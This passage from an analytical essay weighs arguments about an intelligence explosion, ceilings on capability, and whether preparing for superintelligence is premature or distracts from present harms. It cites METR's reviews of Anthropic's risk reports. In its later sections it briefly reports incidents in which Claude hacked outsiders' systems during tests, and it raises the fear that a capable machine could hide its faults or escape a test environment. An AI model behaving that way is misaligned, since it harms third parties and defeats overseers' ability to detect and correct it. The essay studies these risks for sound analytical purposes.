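Without the term in brackets, this would be exponential growth. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, that term equals 0.99, so A grows at 99% of the exponential rate. At 10% of the ceiling, A grows at 90% of that rate, and at half the ceiling, it grows at 50%.

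Suppose some ability starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles every year. The table compares its growth with no ceiling to its growth with two different ceilings.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five years the curves differ by about 3%, which is too small for any realistic measurement of AI to detect. After twenty years, the ability on the curve with the lower ceiling is less than a five-hundredth of the ability on the other. Floridi is therefore right that a rising trend cannot prove superintelligence is coming. METR's time horizons, for example, might keep doubling until they reach a year and then stop.

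But we can know that there is a ceiling without knowing where it is. If human level in the table is 30, the lower ceiling is more than 30 times as high and the upper one more than 30,000 times. Turkeys will certainly stop growing at some weight, but large ostriches weigh more than 250 pounds, so a bird as heavy as a person is quite possible. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the limits that physics allows. Brains have to fit through a birth canal, and their fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about a hundred metres a second, millions of times slower than light.

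If AI capability reaches human level without its growth slowing, that is some evidence against a ceiling just above human level, because growth that follows a logistic curve slows well before it reaches its limit. The evidence is fairly weak, because some limits arrive suddenly, as when developers run out of training data, and developers can hide a slowdown for years by spending more.

### Ceilings above human play

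Skill at chess has a ceiling, perfect play, and for most of the twentieth century nobody knew how far below it the best human players were. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for decades afterward.

Players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player whose rating is d points lower than her opponent's should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

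points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists. The two scales don't match exactly, but a gap of 700 points would give Carlsen less than two points in a hundred games. The best programs now nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position, so they may be close to the ceiling. The curve did flatten, as Floridi would expect, but far above human play.

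Go is similar. Fox's list of failed predictions includes one from 1997 that no machine would ever beat a 9-dan professional, the highest rank. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, four games to one in 2016. The next year its successor beat that version 100 games to none. But in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit.

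Some tasks have much lower ceilings. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could predict a fair coin better than she can. Superintelligence is possible only if most intellectual work is more like chess than like noughts and crosses. Mathematics seems to be. Williams reported that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after generations of mathematicians had failed to do it alone. It is harder to tell whether forecasting elections or running a company is like chess, because much of the outcome may be impossible for anyone to predict.

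### Harder ideas and slow steps

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the next step, the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have not provided the evidence it needs, but he doesn't say that such growth is physically impossible.

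His first reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

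Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a computer can do nine-tenths of a process instantly but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't shrink for much longer.

These objections greatly weaken the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from a time when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom argues that machine intelligence could get easier to improve as it grows,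 but he supports this by assuming that past gains like those of Moore's law came from roughly constant effort, which they did not.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a finding that exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But every 400 Elo points a player gains multiply the ratio of their expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale, and intelligence has no natural unit. The lack of a unit is also a problem for anyone who predicts machines a thousand times as intelligent as people. Chalmers admits that his argument will fail on some scales even if it works on others.

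### When the workforce grows too

Diminishing returns would not by themselves stop an intelligence explosion, because better AI can also do more research. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and take a year to double their own efficiency. The same chips can then do twice as much research. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

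Ord expresses the condition in an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas. Let A be the efficiency of AI, with the supply of chips fixed. Then

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β),

where c is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

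Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law fit the faster case. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in the research needed per doubling means that each one took only about 14% more research than the one before. Companies had to hire more people to keep up, but a workforce that doubled each time would have grown much faster than the amount of research needed. Drug research looks much worse, and nobody is sure which of the two AI research resembles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on preventing severe harm from AGI, reviews estimates for software and finds that the returns may be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

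Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for this reply. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips may not double the rate of progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra computing. An explosion on a fixed supply of chips looks possible if it substitutes well. If it substitutes badly, extra AI researchers would not be enough, and an explosion would happen only if ideas made further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could have produced one without AI.

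How clever the researchers are may also matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough, because greater efficiency still leaves people as the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, while greater capability spreads the same chips over more tasks.

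Tadepalli estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when the total amount of research doubles. An explosion needs both numbers to be above 1. His estimates were 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, but that figure assumes that his model is right, and the model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. An even chance in a simplified model supports neither Good's "unquestionably" nor "utterly implausible".

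Even a successful explosion of this kind might not produce a superintelligence. Ord notes that models based on efficiency describe growth in the supply of labour rather than in intelligence, so the explosion could end with a very large number of competent researchers. He treats these models as a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He also points out that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the time needed to build each generation shrinks towards zero. If training a model always takes three months, there can be only four generations a year, however good each one is.

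Superintelligence does not require infinite growth, though. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and there are about 8.3 billion people. Thorstad rightly uses their prediction to show why rapid growth may not last, but the population has still nearly tripled since 1960.

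Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, through decades of ordinary research. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He considers this too slow to match what most defenders of the singularity mean, though it would still be fast for a government. He acknowledges that some arguments about dangerous AI do not need an explosion, but says that their defenders have more to prove, partly because people would have longer to react and rival projects would have longer to catch up. His objections therefore count much more against a sudden leap than against superintelligence itself.

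### AI research on AI in 2026

Good and Chalmers had no examples of machines that did much to design their successors. By late 2026 there was some direct evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

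Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

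This supports the premise that machines can contribute substantially to designing better machines. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, which counts a little against Thorstad's bottlenecks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. The result also concerns tasks with clear answers, while much research consists of deciding which question to ask.

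OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, which suggests where bottlenecks might be. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go less than twice as fast. The tasks that staff hand over are probably not typical of all research, so the true limit could be higher or lower, and it changes as agents improve. These figures are evidence about how much of the design work machines can do, but not about whether each gain leads to another as large.

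In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This gives some support to the view that better software could produce an explosion in capabilities without ever more chips. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need many chips to find better algorithms, then fast progress at a company with a growing supply of them does not show what would happen with a fixed supply. Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor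 of ten.

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical paper from December 2025, interprets the recent record very differently. It reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. It treats this as refuting Good's argument. But scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so the gains had to shrink. The rising cost is better evidence of diminishing returns, though it doesn't show whether AI systems doing the research could overcome them.

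All this evidence comes from companies where people still choose the goals and do much of the work. It does not show what happens when the designer is more capable than the best human researchers, as in Good's argument and Chalmers's last premise. A single doubling of the pace would be a natural result of giving good researchers a very useful tool, and tools eventually stop improving the work of the people who use them. Repeated doublings would be much better evidence for an explosion if each resulted from the AI systems produced in the previous round, while the number of chips and human researchers stayed about the same.

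## When it is too early to worry

Someone could accept Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and still say it is too early to worry about one. People who say this may mean that superintelligence is too unlikely, that it is too distant, or that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. These are separate claims. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, but that is too distant to affect anyone's plans. A major earthquake in Tokyo tomorrow is very unlikely, but screwing a bookcase to the wall today is still sensible. Death from an untreatable disease can be both likely and near, but nobody can prevent it.

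### Mars and the jet engine

Floridi makes the claim about likelihood. The best-known version of the claim about distance comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots "is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes a longer version, in which Ng imagines that centuries from now Mars is crowded, people there are dying of pollution, and someone asks how he could fail to care. He answers that working on that problem now is not productive. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

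So Ng also claims that nobody can do anything useful yet, because he thinks superintelligence is too far off. His position is milder than Floridi's. According to Fortune, he didn't object to other people setting up committees to study the question, but he didn't want to sit on one.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put more weight on the claim that useful work is not yet possible. TechSpot quotes him comparing the question of how to make advanced AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He told TIME that airliners became very safe only through decades of careful engineering. Anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Gizmodo reports that he also called it counterproductive to regulate existential risk when no system could yet learn as well as a cat.

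Some of LeCun's opponents agreed with him about the timing but disagreed about whether a few decades is a long time. LeCun once said that any risk of an AI apocalypse was at least a few decades away. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this was probably right, and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along.

Floridi rejects this kind of support, calling it "a harmful case of friendly fire" when experts say "not yet" or "not for a long time". If Terminator were merely a long way off, he writes, "we should panic. Immediately." He therefore agrees with the people he criticizes that distance is no reason to relax, so his case depends entirely on the scenario being unlikely. If he is wrong about that, by his own account people should be very worried. Ng and LeCun could be wrong about the likelihood and still think that the work should wait.

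### If and then

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to the way people argue about future technology, mainly in debates about immortality and machine-enhanced minds. An "if and then" argument begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, and the speaker drops the "if" along the way. For example, it is fair to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. But Nordmann finds this turning into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

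Nordmann accuses Bostrom of a similar slide. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann takes this to mean that people have to take something seriously if they can't be sure it is impossible. That is not quite fair, because "could well turn out to be false" implies a substantial chance, which is a much stronger claim than that human-level AI might be possible. But Nordmann is right that the passage gives no evidence for this claim. Bostrom is reasoning from ignorance, as Floridi does when he concludes that AGI is utterly implausible because nobody knows how to begin.

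Floridi compares superintelligence to the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, who would also mean deep trouble if they appeared. The comparison shows that a true "if" sentence is not enough to justify preparing, but not that such sentences are useless. "If the ship hits an iceberg, the passengers will need lifeboats" was a good reason to put enough lifeboats on the *Titanic*, although a collision was unlikely. We should keep the "if" and ask how likely it is, because superintelligence and the Horsemen may differ in likelihood.

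Nordmann contrasts these debates with the one about global warming. People said in 2007 that if the trend continued, the Netherlands would be under water within a few decades. The response was to ask questions about the present, whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, rather than to work out the ethics of living under water.

One of Nordmann's own examples shows the limits of his criticism, because a badly supported forecast turned out to be much closer to the truth than dismissing it would have been. Patients with brain implants could spell out messages at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits (about five letters) a minute in 2006. In the minutes of a workshop, this trend was extrapolated to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no good reason to expect it to continue. The date was wrong, but in 2023 two American teams used implants to let paralysed patients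 communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implants picked up attempts to speak rather than thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on.

Nordmann accepts that some scenarios are reasonable, and says that people can recognise them by seeing, for instance, that they "underwrite currently funded research". In 2007, very little funded research aimed at AGI, but OpenAI and DeepMind have since made it their explicit goal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic that includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Not all of that is for AGI, but by Nordmann's standard people now have good reason to examine what these companies are trying to build.

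### When a mere possibility is enough

The fourth step of Floridi's argument is that the mere possibility of something is no ground for concern. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments that this principle would rule out. He calls them mere possibility arguments, and the negative kind has the form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So people should not do A.

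Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes good ones. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should obviously put it down.

The warning works because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down, gains nothing by pulling the trigger, and would die if he were mistaken. It also works because loaded pistols are common, so the danger is more than a merely logical possibility like dreaming butterflies. The example shows that someone can have a good reason to act without any evidence that the danger is present in the case at hand, but not that people should act on every bare logical possibility.

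People can always come up with another mere possibility argument. For example, almost anything a person does, including nothing, could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which possibilities to set aside.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same action. Research on brain implants might lead to devices that control people's behaviour, but it might also let disabled people move again. If the good result is at least as plausible and important as the bad one, the bad one is no longer a reason to stop the research.

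The test of alternative causes is whether the bad result would be just as plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology said it would create a "nano divide" between those who had it and those who didn't. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do the same, so this is not a reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular.

How well the fear of superintelligence meets these tests depends on what it is meant to justify. Suppose it is meant to justify a permanent ban on building one. A superintelligence might kill everybody, but it might also cure most diseases or prevent some other catastrophe. If all anyone knows is that both are possible, the argument for a ban is weak. Its defenders can reply that extinction is permanent, while a cure can come later. That is true, but many people would die waiting for it. To settle the question, both sides need evidence about how likely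 each outcome is.

The fear might instead be used to justify paying some researchers to study how to control such a machine. This could also backfire. Methods that safety researchers helped develop to make language models follow instructions also made chatbots much more useful, which encouraged companies to build more powerful ones. But to defeat the argument, a critic would have to show that the harm from studying control is as plausible and as serious as the harm from not knowing how to control the machine. That is much harder than showing that a superintelligence might be beneficial.

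The result of the test of alternative causes also depends on who applies it. If one company stops and a competitor builds the same machine six months later, the danger is about as great as if the company had continued, so the argument gives it little reason to stop alone. But the argument could still give all the companies, or their governments, a reason to stop together.

For possibilities that survive these tests, Hansson mentions some signs that a danger is serious, such as novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex, balanced systems. Superintelligence has all of these. People have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. Copies of a program can spread around the world, and extinction is permanent. Economies and governments are complex systems that such a machine could easily disturb. But an alien invasion has all these signs too, so they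 can't show that a danger is plausible.

Hansson later added another check, which is to choose the course that would still be defensible in hindsight, whatever the outcome. A modest research budget would be easy to defend even if superintelligence never came, but a worldwide halt to computing research would not. The pistol argument therefore justifies precautions that sacrifice little more easily than those that sacrifice a lot.

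### Starting before the danger is clear

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers the claim that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. He writes that if astronomers discovered a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. People would start work at once, because they would not know how long it would take to find a way to stop the asteroid. When to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives.

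Russell also thinks that Ng chose the wrong comparison. He instead compares building AGI to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, drink or eat there. Companies are working hard to build AGI, whereas nobody is crowding Mars. His asteroid comparison is less convincing as a reply to Ng's other point. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers can test ways of pushing it aside. In 2016 people knew much less about what a superintelligence would be like, so it was reasonable for Ng to ask what they would do about one.

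Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that the danger may not become clear in time for people who wait for clearer signs before worrying. He cites a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke came into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm helps because everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expects no such signal for AGI, because experts can disagree about what any result means, and even inventors can be wrong about how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he and his brother flew in 1903.

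Yudkowsky needs to show only that a clear warning might not come. Recent events support this, although he chose examples that suit him and many inventions have taken longer than their inventors expected. Mowshowitz's article describes Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. The company wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and not as evidence that the model had bad goals. It later retreated from the letter. If the company that built the model can explain such an incident as a mistake in the setup, people who want to wait for an unmistakable warning may wait too long.

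David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. By the 1970s, when researchers were measuring what lead did to children's brains, refineries and engines all over the world were designed for it. The last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021.

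This is called the Collingridge dilemma because both choices are bad. It gives Russell a reason to start early, but also gives LeCun a reason to think early rules will be the wrong ones. Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse.

The history of jets supports LeCun only in part. Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, so a design existed in the year LeCun chose. Engineers had also been studying how repeated stress weakens metal since the railway accidents of the nineteenth century. That knowledge mattered in 1954, when two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue around openings in the cabin, and manufacturers changed their designs. Useful work on jet safety could therefore begin before jets existed, but LeCun is right that much of the detail had to come from building and flying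 them.

The crashes of the Comet airliners killed a limited number of people, and others could find the wreckage and learn from it. LeCun expects AI to improve in the same way, through small failures and corrections. Russell and Yudkowsky fear that a capable enough machine could hide its faults, or that its first serious failure could be one that nobody can correct. This disagreement is bigger than the one about dates, because LeCun's method would work even if AGI arrived next year, as long as the early failures were small and visible.

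### Fifteen years of preparation

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. Suppose that preparing for superintelligence takes L years and that each year there is a chance p that it arrives. The chance that it arrives before people are ready is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If preparing for superintelligence takes 15 years and the chance of it arriving in any given year is 2%, the chance that it arrives before preparation is finished is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance is 1 − 0.999^15, or about 1.5%.

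| Yearly chance | Years until arrival is more likely than not | Not ready, if preparation takes 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |

These rates roughly match what people believed when Floridi wrote. At 2% a year from 2015, arrival becomes more likely than not in 2049, close to the date that the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave for human-level AI. At 0.1% a year, reaching that point takes about seven centuries, which fits Ng's "hundreds of years". Waiting ten years to start preparing, instead of starting at once, raises the chance of being unprepared from 26% to 40% at the 2% rate, but only from 1.5% to 2.5% at the 0.1% rate.

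Floridi would reject the calculation because he thinks superintelligence is too implausible for its yearly chance, p, to be worth estimating, and L doesn't matter if p is zero.

Ng could accept the formula and put in a very low p, but p can change. Suppose it is 0.1% a year for ten years and then rises to 5% because of some discovery. The chance of arrival within 15 years is then about 23%, nearly as high as with a steady 2%. So Ng could have been right that the chance was low in 2016 and still wrong to conclude that nobody needed to start.

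LeCun disputes that preparation can begin before there is a credible design. If he is right, the lack of a design is not in itself reassuring. If the design appears five years before the machine, and preparation takes 15 years from then, people will be ten years late, however far off the machine is now. LeCun's position is reassuring only if preparation is quick, or if the early machines are weak enough that people can finish preparing while using them. He believes the latter because he expects AI to become capable gradually, so his reassurance depends on that expectation.

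The formula leaves out what happens if people are unprepared. If one in ten unprepared arrivals would end in catastrophe, the 26% becomes a 2.6% chance of catastrophe, and the 1.5% becomes 0.15%. People who think that a superintelligence would probably be harmless, or that early preparation would barely help, can therefore accept a high p and still see little reason to hurry.

### A low risk for now

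Evidence from 2026 is relevant to all three senses of "premature". Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

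METR's staff reviewed that judgement in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they relied on the internal version of the report and did no tests of their own. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

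Someone who thinks the worry is premature can cite this review. Independent evaluators who were willing to criticize the company still concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the models were not capable enough. Ng and LeCun gave much the same reason.

But someone who is worried can cite it too. The companies are spending enormous sums to remove the protection that limited capability provides, and the reviewers were much less impressed by the protections that are supposed to replace it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale". Both sides would also expect the risk to be low today, because the models of 2026 could be fairly safe even if superintelligence were ten years away and very dangerous.

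The reassurance also dates quickly, because it covered only models up to 15 July. If Anthropic's models followed the trend in time horizons that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, their horizons would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

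The claim that nobody can do anything useful has weakened the most. The reviewers identified specific weaknesses, such as monitoring that seemed worse than the public evidence suggested, and Anthropic can work on these now. LeCun could answer that language models will not lead to human-level AI, so lessons from them may not apply to whatever does. Some surely won't, but it would be surprising if learning how to detect a deceptive program, or stop one from escaping a test environment, were useful for only one kind of network.

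### AI as normal technology

Another group of critics accepts that AI will change the world but expects the change to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They reject treating it like a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

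Some researchers expect most of the delay before AI has large effects to come after its invention. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. If AI spreads like this, people have longer to prepare than the date of AGI suggests. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of being invented each year, needs ten years after that before it can do large-scale harm, and takes 15 years to prepare for. People are then caught unprepared only if the invention comes within five years. The chance of that is about 10%, compared with 26% if the harm could follow at once.

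The delay is realistic for harms that depend on people adopting the machine. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it can use the system to treat patients. But a thief doesn't have to wait for a bank to adopt his software. A company that uses AI to do AI research doesn't need anyone else's permission either, so a superintelligence could emerge there while most businesses were still learning to use much older models.

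In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, though he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, which is the kind of evidence that would come before a discontinuity, though it isn't one itself.

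In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will study self-improvement as well as the obstacles to AI's spread. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They recommend a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected.

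Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from a failure. A hospital that can work from paper records when its network goes down is safer whether the attacker is a teenager or an AI agent. So people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on a good deal of preparation, all of which can start before anyone knows how a superintelligence would be designed. They disagree about how much protection it would give. Paper records and backups work because attackers usually miss something, and a machine much more capable than its defenders might not miss anything.

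## Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Preparing for superintelligence takes time and money that people could spend on other problems. The fifth step of Floridi's argument is that worrying about superintelligence distracts from real harms. In 2015 he called the subject a recipe for "a debate of mass distraction". He thought it worried people in rich countries who had forgotten about famine, terrorism, financial crises and religious intolerance. In 2022 he called it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios when 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation.

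Other critics focus more narrowly on the harms of AI itself. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month the editors of *Nature* replied in an editorial, and Price quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (existential risks are mainly risks of human extinction). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' two complaints, that such talk encourages countries to race to build more powerful AI and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

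The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna add that the talk is good for business. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. They call this language "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" and say it makes companies look powerful while people overlook the damage the companies' products do every day. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a thief. The detectives admitted the mistake only when he held the picture from the video next to his face.

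All these versions of the charge need two premises:

1. Present harms deserve attention more than superintelligence does.
2. Attention to superintelligence reduces the attention that present harms get.

The first claim is mainly about values, and the second is about facts. If the second is false, talk of superintelligence may be silly, but it doesn't do the damage that Floridi describes. If the first is false, diverting some attention might be good.

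The first premise also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Two people who are equally angry about what happened to Williams will probably disagree about whether Schumer's forum was a waste of time if one puts the chance that AI kills everyone at one in a million and the other puts it at one in ten. It also matters what extra attention would achieve. A lawyer can get an innocent man out of jail this week, but nobody can be sure what another week of work on superintelligence would accomplish. So someone could think a catastrophe is fairly likely and still put present harms first.

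### Whether concern is scarce

Nordmann gave a general reason for the second premise in his 2007 article on "if and then" arguments. He wrote that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that people must not squander it on incredible futures. He thought ethicists who did so were neglecting less spectacular changes already under way in nanotechnology.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethicists refused to discuss speculative scenarios, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, and they would have to give up some of their most important projects. She thought it was irrelevant whether a scenario was speculative, and that ethicists and scientists should work on whatever does most for what is most valuable. That can include preparing for a very unlikely outcome, if it would be bad enough.

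Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this overlooks the fact that an ethicist who spends a year on one question can't spend it on another. They pointed out that many ethicists had discussed the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine could read, while few had discussed deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease but could also alter their moods and even their personalities. They also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of it, because serious discussion made their promises more credible. Bender and Hanna now say much the same about AI companies.

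Roache is right about the standard, and Nordmann and Rip don't really reject it. They think ethicists who applied it honestly would spend less time on mind reading. But their own figures suggest that concern is less scarce than Nordmann thought. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto complained that hardly anyone was publishing on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Some of that effort probably came from other branches of ethics, but a country that wants more ethicists can train and pay more of them over ten years, so concern is much less scarce for a country over that time than for one person in a single week.

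### Four supposed effects

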